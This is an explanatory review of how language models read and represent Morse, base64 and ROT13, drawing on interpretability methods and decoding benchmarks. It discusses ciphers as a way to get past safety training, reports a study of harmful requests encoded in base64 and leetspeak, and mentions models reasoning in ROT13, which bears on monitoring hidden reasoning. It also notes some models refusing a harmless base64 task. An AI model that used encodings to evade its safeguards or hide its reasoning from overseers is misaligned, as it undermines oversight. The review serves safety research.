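# How language models represent Morse, base64 and ROT13 compared with plain language

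## What an encoded prompt is, and what "the same representation" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It learned to do this mostly from ordinary writing. Users can ask it a question in English, in Swahili, or in English encoded in Morse code, base64 (which represents computer data as printable characters) or ROT13 (which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet). Capable models answer at least some of these encoded questions correctly. It is much less clear whether an encoded question activates the same internal concepts as the English one, or whether the model reaches the same answer in a different way.

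The difference matters for safety because developers train models to refuse certain requests, mostly using ordinary language. If a model represents an encoded request with the same internal concepts as the English original, that training should carry over. Otherwise, developers have to train on encoded examples too or put a filter around the model, and a filter that judges meaning still has to recover the meaning of the encoded request. *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Gross, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers had used ciphers to get past safeguards, and describes the way models represent ciphers internally as largely unstudied.

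The plaintext is the ordinary-language text that an encoded string stands for. An encoding is any fixed, reversible way of rewriting that text, and a cipher is an encoding that substitutes or reorders letters or tokens, as ROT13 does. None of these encodings keeps the text secret. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, which standardises base64, warns that such encodings visually hide a password but provide no other confidentiality.

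### The word "water" in four forms

| Form | The word |
|---|---|
| Plain English | `water` |
| ROT13 | `jngre` |
| Base64 | `d2F0ZXI=` |
| Morse | `.-- .- - . .-.` |

ROT13 is the simplest of the three encodings. It replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, wrapping from z back to a, so "water" becomes "jngre". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the shift twice restores the original. Word lengths, capitalization and punctuation don't change. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Jryy, vg jnf abg rknpgyl cynaarq sebz gur ortvaavat" for "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Repeated letters stay repeated, so the double l in "Well" becomes a double y.

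Morse gives each letter its own sequence of dots and dashes. The sequences differ in length, so the gaps between letters are part of the code. Without them, the ten marks for "water" could also spell "pmer". Morse doesn't distinguish capital from lowercase letters, which makes it slightly lossy.

Base64 does not work on letters at all. A computer stores each letter of "water" as a byte, a number written with eight binary digits (bits). The encoder takes three bytes at a time, which makes 24 bits, and cuts these into four groups of six. Six bits can express any number from 0 to 63, and the encoder looks that number up in a table of 64 characters: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, then + and /. Here is the whole calculation:

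```
letters      w        a        t      |    e        r
bytes     01110111 01100001 01110100  | 01100101 01110010
sixes     011101 110110 000101 110100 | 011001 010111 001000
numbers     29     54      5     52   |   25     23      8
output       d      2      F      0   |    Z      X      I    =
```

The second group has only two bytes, or 16 bits. The encoder adds two zero bits to reach 18, which fills three characters, and puts an equals sign in the fourth place.

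Base64 splits text into groups of six bits, which don't line up with the eight-bit letters. In `d2F0ZXI=`, the encoding of "water", the character `2` holds the last two bits of w and the first four bits of a. The encoding of a word therefore depends on where it starts in the text. A space in front moves every bit along by eight places, so " water" becomes `IHdhdGVy`. Two bytes in front give a third alignment, so "a water" becomes `YSB3YXRlcg==`. Three bytes in front restore the original alignment, so "my water" becomes `bXkgd2F0ZXI=`. Inside a longer base64 text, "water" appears as `d2F0ZX`, `dhdGVy` or `3YXRlc`, not counting the characters that also depend on neighbouring text.

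Base64 can encode the same word in three ways, depending on where the word starts in the text. The source code of YARA-X, a tool that searches files for patterns, gives the example of "ipsum", which can appear as `aXBzdW`, `lwc3Vt` or `pcHN1b`. YARA-X searches for all three. A language model has no such rule built in, so anything it learns about base64 has to account for three spellings of each word, and more when capitalization varies ("Water" at the start of a text is `V2F0ZXI=`). ROT13 and Morse encode a word the same way wherever it appears.

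### Tokens, layers and activations

The network receives text as tokens, chunks of characters that it takes in as single units, rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) summarises the usual method, byte-pair encoding, as keeping frequent words whole and splitting rare ones. In one of its examples, "unhappiness" is split into "un", "h" and "appiness". "Water" is frequent and is a single token, which is partly why Gross and colleagues included it in their word list.

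Encoded words are rare strings, so tokenizers split them into pieces. The splits vary by tokenizer and may not line up with the four-character groups of base64 or the letters of a Morse message. Encoding can also increase the number of tokens. Bacon's cipher, for example, writes every letter as a group of five symbols. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025), which tested models on harmless enciphered texts, reports that text in this cipher takes 7.93 times as many tokens as the original. Morse lengthens text in a similar way, but this figure does not apply to it.

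*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives non-technical readers the standard description of what happens next. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each adjust it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Within each layer, a component called attention lets each position draw on the vectors of earlier positions but not later ones. A second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token.

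Models are good at putting split words back together. Kaplan and colleagues took ordinary words that Llama2-7B, a small open-weight model, normally receives whole, and split them artificially, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". For 93.2% of the words, the activation at the last fragment matched the whole word in at least one layer. When they introduced typos instead, the figure fell to 66%. Among longer words that the tokenizer always splits, 22.6% were not recovered as whole words from any layer.

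In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how twelve models merge word fragments. Attention carries a weak signal from the earlier fragment to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last fragment's own representation. This happens over roughly the first 6 to 30% of the layers. The merging can fail for some splits of a word. Llama2-7B handled "ad" plus "vanced" much as it handled the intact word, but after "advance" plus "d", its top continuations were "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word.

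These experiments all used fragments that spell the word correctly, or nearly so, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". The pieces of `jngre` don't spell "water" until the model has also substituted the letters, and in base64 it must also work out how the characters align with the original letters. So merging fragments is probably necessary for reading an encoded word, but it is not enough, and the drop from clean splits to typos suggests that small errors can disrupt it.

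### Four things that "the same" could mean

If the activations for `water` and `jngre` were identical, the model could not answer the question "What code is this in?" A milder version of this problem arises when one language is written in two scripts. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts and in Latin letters. A simple classifier could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly from activations in the later layers. Yet adding a fixed vector to the activations could switch the script of the model's output while largely preserving its meaning. Form and content can evidently vary somewhat independently, so the interesting question is whether an encoded prompt and its plain version share a representation of their content.

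That could mean at least four things, in rising order of strength:

1. Recoverability: somebody with access to the activations for the encoded text can work out the plaintext from them.
2. Detector transfer: a detector trained only on plaintext activations, for mentions of liquids, say, also works on encoded text.
3. Shared features: the same small internal components respond to the plaintext and to its encoding.
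4. Interchangeability: putting the activation from one version in place of the other leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

The order is rough, because a detector could carry over by luck, using a cue unrelated to meaning, and two prompts could share many features without sharing the one that matters for refusal. Each claim is also measured with a different tool, and each tool can mislead in a different way.

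Recovering the plaintext from a model's representations is weaker evidence of decoding by the model than it sounds. An encoding is reversible by definition, so the encoded tokens already determine the plaintext before the network processes them. A sufficiently powerful decoder could recover "water" from the input vectors alone, which would only demonstrate the decoder's ability. Recovery is informative about the network only when the decoder is too simple to break the code by itself.

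The logit lens is such a tool. It applies the model's own unembedding step to an intermediate activation, as if the network had stopped there. In the notation of Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, slightly tidied, with *h* for the activation at layer *l* and *W* for the unembedding matrix, the scores are

softmax( *W* · norm( *h*<sub>*l*</sub> ) )

and the lens reports the token with the highest score. If "water" comes out on top at layer 20 while the model is processing `jngre`, the network has done some decoding, since the lens contains no knowledge of ROT13.

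The lens is only an approximation, though. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never show up as a top token. The lens also normally shows the next word, because unembedding is meant to predict it. To find out which word the model had just taken in, Kaplan and colleagues had to compare activations with the input vectors of the vocabulary instead. This difference matters for ciphers because much of the evidence comes from models writing in them. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), for example, researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT13, and the lens recovered English words best from the intermediate-to-late layers. The model was about to encode those words, whereas a model reading someone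 else's ROT13 has to decode it.

Detector transfer uses a linear probe. The researcher collects activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* is high for activations *h* from the first group and low for those from the second. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Busigin and Pinter fitted such a probe to early-layer activations to predict whether a split word would merge properly. It reached 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 in running text.

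A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it can succeed for the wrong reason. Kaplan and colleagues guarded against the second problem when they trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to tell real words from shuffled fragments. It reached 89% accuracy at the last fragment, but it might only have been recognising common sequences of fragments. They therefore repeated the test one fragment earlier, where the sequences are just as common but the word is incomplete, and accuracy dropped to 61%.

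Training on plaintext and testing on encoded text is a stricter test than either, because the probe can't learn the quirks of the encoding. But failure is also ambiguous. Encoding might shift all the activations by the same amount, so that the probe still ranks every example correctly but no score crosses the alarm threshold. The deployed detector would then miss everything despite an excellent AUROC.

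A probe answers one question at a time. To compare the content of two activations more broadly, researchers break them up into features, directions in activation space that each respond to one recognisable property. They often find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a handful of entries in a large dictionary. In one common version the rebuilt activation is

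*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> TopK( *W*<sub>enc</sub> *x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub> ) + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

where TopK keeps the K strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. The surviving entries are the active features, and a comparison of `water` with `jngre` becomes a comparison of two short lists. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this approach on a one-layer model and found, among many others, a feature for base64 text. That one is a feature of form. It would respond to `d2F0ZXI=` and to the base64 for "chair" alike, so a raw count of overlapping features says little until somebody has sorted form from content.

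The dictionary itself is open to doubt. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without ground truth, nobody can verify whether a feature is genuine or a geometric by-product of the reconstruction. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes researchers as drawing their interpretations from a replacement network that serves as a proxy for the model. An autoencoder trained mainly on ordinary prose may also reconstruct Morse badly, so a missing "water" feature could be the autoencoder's failure rather than the model's.

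Testing the claim that two representations are interchangeable requires activation patching, because it changes the model's activations, while lenses, probes and autoencoders only observe them. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the difference between the two answers. Busigin and Pinter applied the method to split words. They took a single attention output from the run for "po" plus "or" and inserted it into the run for "err" plus "or", and the model's late activation then aligned with "poor".

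To test an encoded word, a researcher could take the prompt "The freezing point of water in degrees Celsius is" and replace the activation at "water" with one from a run on `jngre`, its ROT13 form. If the model still answers 0, the two activations may be interchangeable, or the patch may have come too late, after other positions had already picked up "water" from earlier layers. The test therefore needs a control. Patching in an activation from `zrephel`, the ROT13 for "mercury", at the same place should move the answer to about −39. The researcher must also choose which token's activation to use, since `jngre` covers several tokens and "water" only one. The last token is the natural choice, given how models merge split words, but a negative result there could just mean that the meaning is represented elsewhere. For this reason, researchers normally test many layers, positions and prompt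 pairs.

### Implicit reading and explicit decoding

Suppose a model receives "Ng jung grzcrengher qbrf jngre serrmr?" and replies "0 °C". The plaintext is "At what temperature does water freeze?", so the answer is right. The model could have reached it in two quite different ways.

In implicit reading, the model recovers the meaning in its activations without writing out the plaintext. In explicit decoding, it first writes "At what temperature does water freeze?", either in its reasoning or in the reply. It then works from plain English in familiar tokens, so it can process the question as it would any other English text. Explicit decoding therefore doesn't show whether the activations for the encoded string represented its meaning. The model could have converted the string letter by letter, replacing j with w, for example, and not represented the concept of water until it had written the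 English word.

Because attention runs only backwards, text that the model writes later cannot change the activations for the encoded string. Researchers can therefore separate implicit reading from written translation by measuring activations at the encoded tokens, or just after them and before the first word of output. Gross and colleagues took a related precaution by instructing their models not to think and to output only the answer. That removes written working, although in the trials that asked for a translation into English, the answer was itself the plaintext.

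Being able to decode a cipher does not guarantee that a model can reason in it. Guo, in research for the Anthropic Fellows Program, used fine-tuning or examples in the prompt to teach models to reason through mathematics problems in simple ciphers. Reasoning in cipher gave better results than answering directly only when the cipher was very simple. With moderately difficult ciphers, the models could translate the text into English but gained nothing from reasoning in the cipher. The models had to write the cipher as well as read it, so the result does not rule out implicit reading of a short encoded question. It does mean that a good score on a decoding test is weak evidence that a model can work with the content while it is still encoded.

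## When models can read encoded text

A model's concept of water can affect how it handles `d2F0ZXI=` only if the model decodes this base64 string to "water", either in its activations or in the text it writes. How often models succeed depends on the encoding, the model and how ordinary the encoded sentence is.

In an example from the blog post *LLMs Understand Base64*, the prompt `V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGaW5sYW5kPw==`, which is base64 for "What is the capital of Finland?", worked just as well as the English question. But the behaviour was inconsistent, and models sometimes replied in base64, decoded the question without answering it, or refused to respond. A model that decodes the question has clearly read it, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model read it.

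Models fail when they know neither the key nor the language. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model received text encrypted with an unknown letter substitution, along with some examples and word meanings, and had to guess the language and decipher the text. When the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English. Breaking such a cipher takes codebreaking skill and plenty of ciphertext. Morse, base64 and ROT13 are much easier to decode because their rules are public and the web has many examples.

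### Common ciphers and likely sentences

The number of examples a model has seen in training matters a great deal. Early evidence comes from shift ciphers, the family that includes ROT13. Shifting "water" forward by one letter gives `xbufs`, by two `ycvgt` and by three `zdwhu`. A person who can undo one of these can undo all of them. In a 2023 study, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences from a news site under each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt always named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It scored about 50% on ROT13 and below 3% on every remaining shift. GPT-3.5 scored 21% on ROT13 and 0% on the others.

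Frequency explains this pattern better than difficulty, which can't account for it because a shift of two is no harder than a shift of three. Shifts of one, three and thirteen are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. Tutorials tend to use a shift of one, Julius Caesar used three, and online forums use thirteen (ROT13) to hide spoilers. ROT13 appears about 60 times as often as a shift of two. However, GPT-4 did worse on ROT13 than on shifts of one and three, even though ROT13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of forums and tutorials. In later experiments, Guo also found that models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining data, and that this ability improved only slowly with extra fine-tuning.

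How accurately a model decodes text also depends on how likely the plaintext is. McCoy and colleagues took sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", swapped in unlikely words to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the result into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". The rule for decoding ROT13 is the same for all three, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and only 13% of the shuffled ones.

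Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this. The probability of a plaintext, given the ciphertext, is

P(plaintext | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext)

For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct plaintext and 0 for everything else, so it doesn't matter how likely the sentence was to begin with. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to near misses, so the second factor can change the answer. In ROT13, "owl" is `bjy` and "own" is `bja`. Suppose a model treats `bjy` as 100 times more likely to come from "owl" than from "own". After "building a bridge of their", "own" might be 10,000 times more likely than "owl", which would make "own" 100 times more likely overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do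 it.

When an encoded sentence contained one word that was slightly wrong for its context, both models produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct decoding. GPT-4 changed a bridge "of their owl" to one "of their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" to one with "others". These errors are small, and the model had evidently decoded most of the sentence.

When a cipher was largely unfamiliar to GPT-4, its output bore little relation to the input. Its ROT13 answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct text, compared with 68.4 for a shift of ten. Many of the answers for a shift of ten were famous quotations. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be, that is the question". In other mistakes, it drew on the instructions. With a shift of two, it decoded "This decision was influenced by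 the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". Both outputs were fluent English sentences that gave the user no sign that the decoding had failed.

### Writing out the working

In these tests, models had to answer straight away. They do better when they can decode one letter at a time in writing. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 single seven-letter words encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without written working and averaged 32% with it.

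That is still a poor score for a simple task. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers in place of letters, so the arithmetic wasn't the problem. With letters, common words were easier than nonsense strings, and accuracy rose from 26% to 70% as the plaintext became more likely. Accuracy fell with longer shifts, as one would expect if every step carried some risk of error, but recovered towards a shift of 25, which the model could undo by moving one letter forward. It also jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most steps but is the most familiar. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model combined memorization with noisy reasoning. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

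Training models to reason at length improved their accuracy on ciphers, but they still decoded likely text better than unlikely text. In a follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, decoded shift ciphers with 47% accuracy for the least likely plaintexts and 92% for the most likely. Unlike earlier models, it could also handle rare shifts. On likely sentences, it was about as accurate with a shift of twelve as with ROT13. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the shift of twelve, and was less accurate with it than with ROT13 on less likely sentences.

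A model may therefore solve a rare cipher entirely through explicit decoding, so success alone doesn't show that it uses the same concepts for encoded text and plain language. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and disclosed only its length, so nobody outside the company could check what the model had written before it answered.

### Morse and base64

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, tested Morse alongside eight other schemes. They encoded the same 501 texts in each scheme and asked models to recover the plaintext and explain their thinking, but did not name the scheme or give examples. The table shows the share of texts each model recovered exactly for Morse, a shift of three letters, Atbash (which reverses the alphabet, so a becomes z) and Bacon's cipher. The last column scores Morse more leniently, by how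 similar the model's answer is to the correct text, character by character.

| Model | Morse | Shift of three | Atbash | Bacon | Morse, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
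| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Maskey and colleagues take this as evidence that models decode only the schemes that were common in their training data. That fits Morse and the shift of three, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled Atbash so much better than GPT-4o did, or why Gemini 1.5 Pro couldn't read Morse, which was surely in the training data of all these models. Some of the gap must come from differences in training or in how each model responded to the prompt. Mistral 7B, for instance, often failed to follow the instructions. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt, one for each scheme, raised GPT-4o's score from 0.66 to 0.90 on the shift of three but only from 0.12 to 0.17 on Atbash.

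Exact recovery seems too strict a test of reading, judging by the similarity scores. The benchmark also included AES, a modern encryption standard that no model can break by reading, and similarity scores on it ranged from 0.10 to 0.21. A wrong answer can therefore score about 0.2 by chance. Mistral Large recovered only 9% of the Morse texts exactly, but its similarity score of 0.51 was well above that level, so it probably recovered large parts of many texts. A model that decodes only part of a request might recognise its topic but get the details wrong.

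Maskey and colleagues also partly attribute the poor scores to tokens, which don't match the single characters that most encodings work on. Even so, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both spelled more than 99% of 1,000 ordinary words correctly when McCoy and colleagues tested them. Each of those words was a single token, however, and encoded words rarely are.

The most detailed scores for base64 come from *Base64Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,700 texts that each model had to encode and decode without tools and with little or no reasoning. The texts range from common words to long strings of random characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered perfectly 75.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7%, and GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting 65.8%. When answers only had to be 95% similar to the correct text, the two Claude models' scores rose to 91.6% and 89.7%. Models with around 8 billion parameters were close to useless,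 though Llama 3.1 8B could handle some common words.

*Base64Bench* argues that the larger models must have learned something like the base64 algorithm, because they also succeed on random text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of random strings about 130 characters long, which it can't have memorised or guessed from a likely plaintext. But base64 encodes three characters at a time, so `d2F0` is always "wat" and `ZXI=` is always "er". Decoding a 130-character string takes about 43 of these small conversions, and letters and digits allow only 238,328 combinations of three. A large model could have memorised many of those from the web. If errors are independent, decoding 58% of the strings perfectly implies that the model got almost 99% of the groups right. The model decodes base64 well without written working, but the benchmark can't show whether it calculates the conversions or looks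 them up. A model that looks them up would still have to join "wat" and "er" to get "water".

Writing encoded text is usually harder for a model than reading it. Most of the models in *Base64Bench* decoded better than they encoded. GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences from ROT13 but encoded only 21% of comparable ones. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* reports that four open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, couldn't be prompted to write legible ROT13 even when reasoning about the capital of Hawaii, although Claude 3.5 Haiku could. Such a failure doesn't show that a model can't read ROT13.

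These scores are all for models from 2025 or earlier. Newer large models can probably read at least as much encoded text, given how much scores rose between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Harmful requests in an unfamiliar form

But researchers do much of their safety testing on smaller models. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) studied how such models respond to harmful requests that they may not be able to read. He rewrote each of 300 plain-English requests in six other ways, which made 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered every prompt, giving 10,500 responses.

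The usual way to score such a test is to count refusals, or harmful answers. Maddula used four labels:

- Harmful compliance: the model understood the request and gave usable help, even if it began with a warning.
- Safe response: the model understood the request and gave no usable help. Refusals count here.
- Comprehension failure: the model didn't recover what the prompt asked. It may have answered a different question, for example, or called readable text illegible.
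- Indeterminate: the output was blank, garbled or otherwise impossible to classify.

Across all prompts, 67.24% of responses were safe, 20.56% were comprehension failures, 11.73% were harmful and 0.47% were indeterminate. These rates varied widely with the form of the request. In the table, "look-alike letters" means Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones, and leetspeak replaces letters with digits, as in "w473r" for "water". Each base64 string came with a short English instruction to decode and follow it.

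| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| Added emojis | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 0.47% |
| Leetspeak and emojis | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.73% |
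| Leetspeak, look-alikes and emojis | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 0.73% |
| Base64 | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 1.33% |

Base64 nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also cut the share of safe responses by more than half. Counting only harmful answers would therefore make the models look almost perfectly safe. The models had given harmful answers to 343 of the plain-English prompts. When Maddula put the same requests to the same models in base64, none of the responses was harmful, but 299 were comprehension failures, 34 were safe and 10 were indeterminate.

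In the starkest case, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 91% of the plain requests and to none of the base64 ones, where 96.67% of its responses were comprehension failures. Its safety training was the same in both cases. If a later version learned to read base64 and nothing else changed, there is little reason to expect its rate of harmful answers to base64 requests to stay at zero.

Many of the failures took a form that Maddula calls hallucinated benignity, in which the model writes that it has decoded the text and then carries out an unrelated, harmless task. Mistral 7B answered a request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce, one about breaking into Wi-Fi networks with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane, and one about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 3 4B answered a request about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday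 party.

This closely resembles GPT-4's response to a shift of ten, including the Shakespeare. When a model can get almost nothing from the ciphertext, it produces text that would be likely without it, and such text is mostly harmless. It also claims to have decoded the string because replies to such prompts normally begin that way. This explanation is an inference from the outputs, as Maddula didn't examine activations. Mistral 7B misread leetspeak in a different way, taking "573p-by-573p" ("step-by-step") as a request for a 573-by-573-pixel image.

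The 65.60% comprehension failure rate for base64 may be too high. A fixed rule labelled short refusals as safe, and a large language model that could see the original request judged almost everything else. A human annotator who checked 100 randomly chosen responses agreed with 93 of the labels, but agreement was much lower for comprehension failures. Among 29 responses to leetspeak, mixed and base64 prompts that the automated judge had labelled as comprehension failures, the annotator confirmed 19, called six safe and two harmful, and couldn't classify two. If the same share of the base64 labels were correct, the rate would be about 43%. This is a rough guess from a small sample covering three kinds of prompt, but even 43% would be far above the 0.27% for plain English.

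The study has other limitations. Maddula ran each prompt only once, on compressed versions of the models, and the compression may have made reading harder. Three of the five models were also told to keep their answers short, which makes comparisons between models less reliable, and many responses from Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B broke off before the end. Most importantly, the study included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether Mistral 7B would also answer a harmless base64 question with a recipe, or whether the odd replies were specific to harmful requests.

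### Refusals without understanding

The safe responses to base64, which came mostly from two models, are harder to interpret than the failures. Gemma 2 9B gave safe responses to 83% of the base64 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B had a comprehension failure rate of 27%, no harmful answers and almost no indeterminate ones, so at least 72% of its responses were safe. The other three models had comprehension failure rates above 91%.

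The result for Llama 3.1 8B is puzzling because the model could handle only some common words in *Base64Bench*. It may have recovered one or two alarming words from each request, which could be enough to trigger a refusal even if it couldn't have written out the whole sentence. Or it may have recovered nothing and refused because an instruction to follow a block of encoded text looked suspicious. Maddula acknowledges that a short refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the full request. The labelling rule still counts the refusal as safe, which is reasonable when deciding whether to deploy the model, since the user gets no harmful help either way.

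One result supports the explanation that models treat the format itself as suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B had more comprehension failures on leetspeak (37%) than on base64, although leetspeak leaves many of the letters in place. The model may read base64 better, but it seems at least as likely that it attempted an answer to leetspeak, and not to base64, because leetspeak looks more like English.

Larger models also refuse encoded text that contains nothing harmful. *Base64Bench* left out Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or set off output filters too often. Its test strings included fake passwords and keys, so the models may have been reacting to those rather than to base64 itself. In a safety test made up only of harmful requests, the same refusals would have looked like good judgement.

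Maddula also tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, but left it out of the main results because part of its run used different generation settings. In that part, all 300 base64 outputs were blank, apparently because of a limit on how much the model could generate. A test that only counted harmful answers would have scored these blank outputs as perfectly safe.

Asking Llama 3.1 8B harmless questions in base64 would help considerably in showing whether it refuses harmful requests because it has read them or because they are encoded. If it refused "What is the capital of Finland?" about as often as the harmful requests, it would be reacting to the encoding. If it answered "Helsinki", its refusals of the harmful requests would be much better evidence that it had read them.

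## What the intermediate layers contain

A model's reply often doesn't show whether the model read a base64 request or only recognised it as base64, but the model's activations may hold better evidence. Four studies from 2025 used the logit lens to look for plaintext words inside models that were working with ciphers. Some of the models were writing in cipher, and others were reading it. Finding "water" in a model's activations is not very surprising when the model is about to write `jngre`, but it would mean much more if the model had only read `jngre`.

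### Plain word first, cipher last

Gross and colleagues covered the widest range of encodings. They tested three open models on ten encodings, using 15 common words such as "water", "horse" and "money". In the translation task, the model saw an English word and had to write it in the encoding. In the reverse-dictionary task, it saw a short definition and had to find the word before encoding it. The two tasks gave 30 prompts per encoding, each with two or three worked examples. The researchers did not fine-tune the models. They also tested GPT-5, but only for accuracy, since its activations are not public. The table shows the number of exact answers out of 30.

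| Encoding | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Morse | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Leetspeak | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Rail fence (zigzag reordering) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Atbash | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère (the shift varies along the word) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
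| Shift of three | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |

Many of the wrong answers from Llama and Gemma were only one or two characters off, but Gross and colleagues applied the lens only to prompts that the model had answered correctly. For Llama, that left 20 of 300 prompts, of which 12 were in leetspeak and none were in ROT13, Morse or base64.

When Llama turned "water" into the leetspeak `w4t3r`, the English word appeared in the lens output at about layers 22 to 24 of 32. The word began to break up at layer 28, and the leetspeak characters appeared only in layers 31 and 32. For the first token of the answer, the lens output changed from "water" to "wat", then "wa", then "w". For the second, it changed from "water" to "ate" and then "4". Qwen went through the same steps later in the network, with the whole word at layer 32 of 36, the pieces at layers 34 and 35, and the encoded characters at layers 35 and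 36. Gross and colleagues compare this with translation between natural languages, where the target language also tends to appear late.

The translation prompt contains the word "water", so the model could have copied it from there. The reverse-dictionary task is a better test because the prompt contains only a definition. Gemma still had the English word at layer 33 of 42 and encoded it in leetspeak at layer 40, and the other two models behaved similarly. However, Gross and colleagues describe this task inconsistently. In their account of the results, the model receives `znpuvar` and has to answer "machine", which would be a reading task. But the sequence they report for Gemma ends with encoding, which fits the version where the prompt is a definition.

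Leetspeak is also a very mild cipher. It leaves the w, t and r of "water" in place, so a model can write it by changing a couple of letters late in its computation. A model writing base64 can't convert one letter at a time, because two of the four characters in each full group depend on two neighbouring letters.

Gemma handled base64 differently. The lens never showed the English word or its pieces, and the first two characters of the base64 answer appeared directly. The lens can detect English words in Gemma, since it did so when the same model wrote leetspeak. Gemma may have memorised the base64 forms of common words, because a word at the start of a text always has the same base64 spelling and every test word was at the start. Or it may have used the representation of "water" at the place where the word appeared in the prompt, without rebuilding it at the position where the answer began.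 The lens results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a model can encode a word correctly without the plain English word appearing at the position where it writes the answer.

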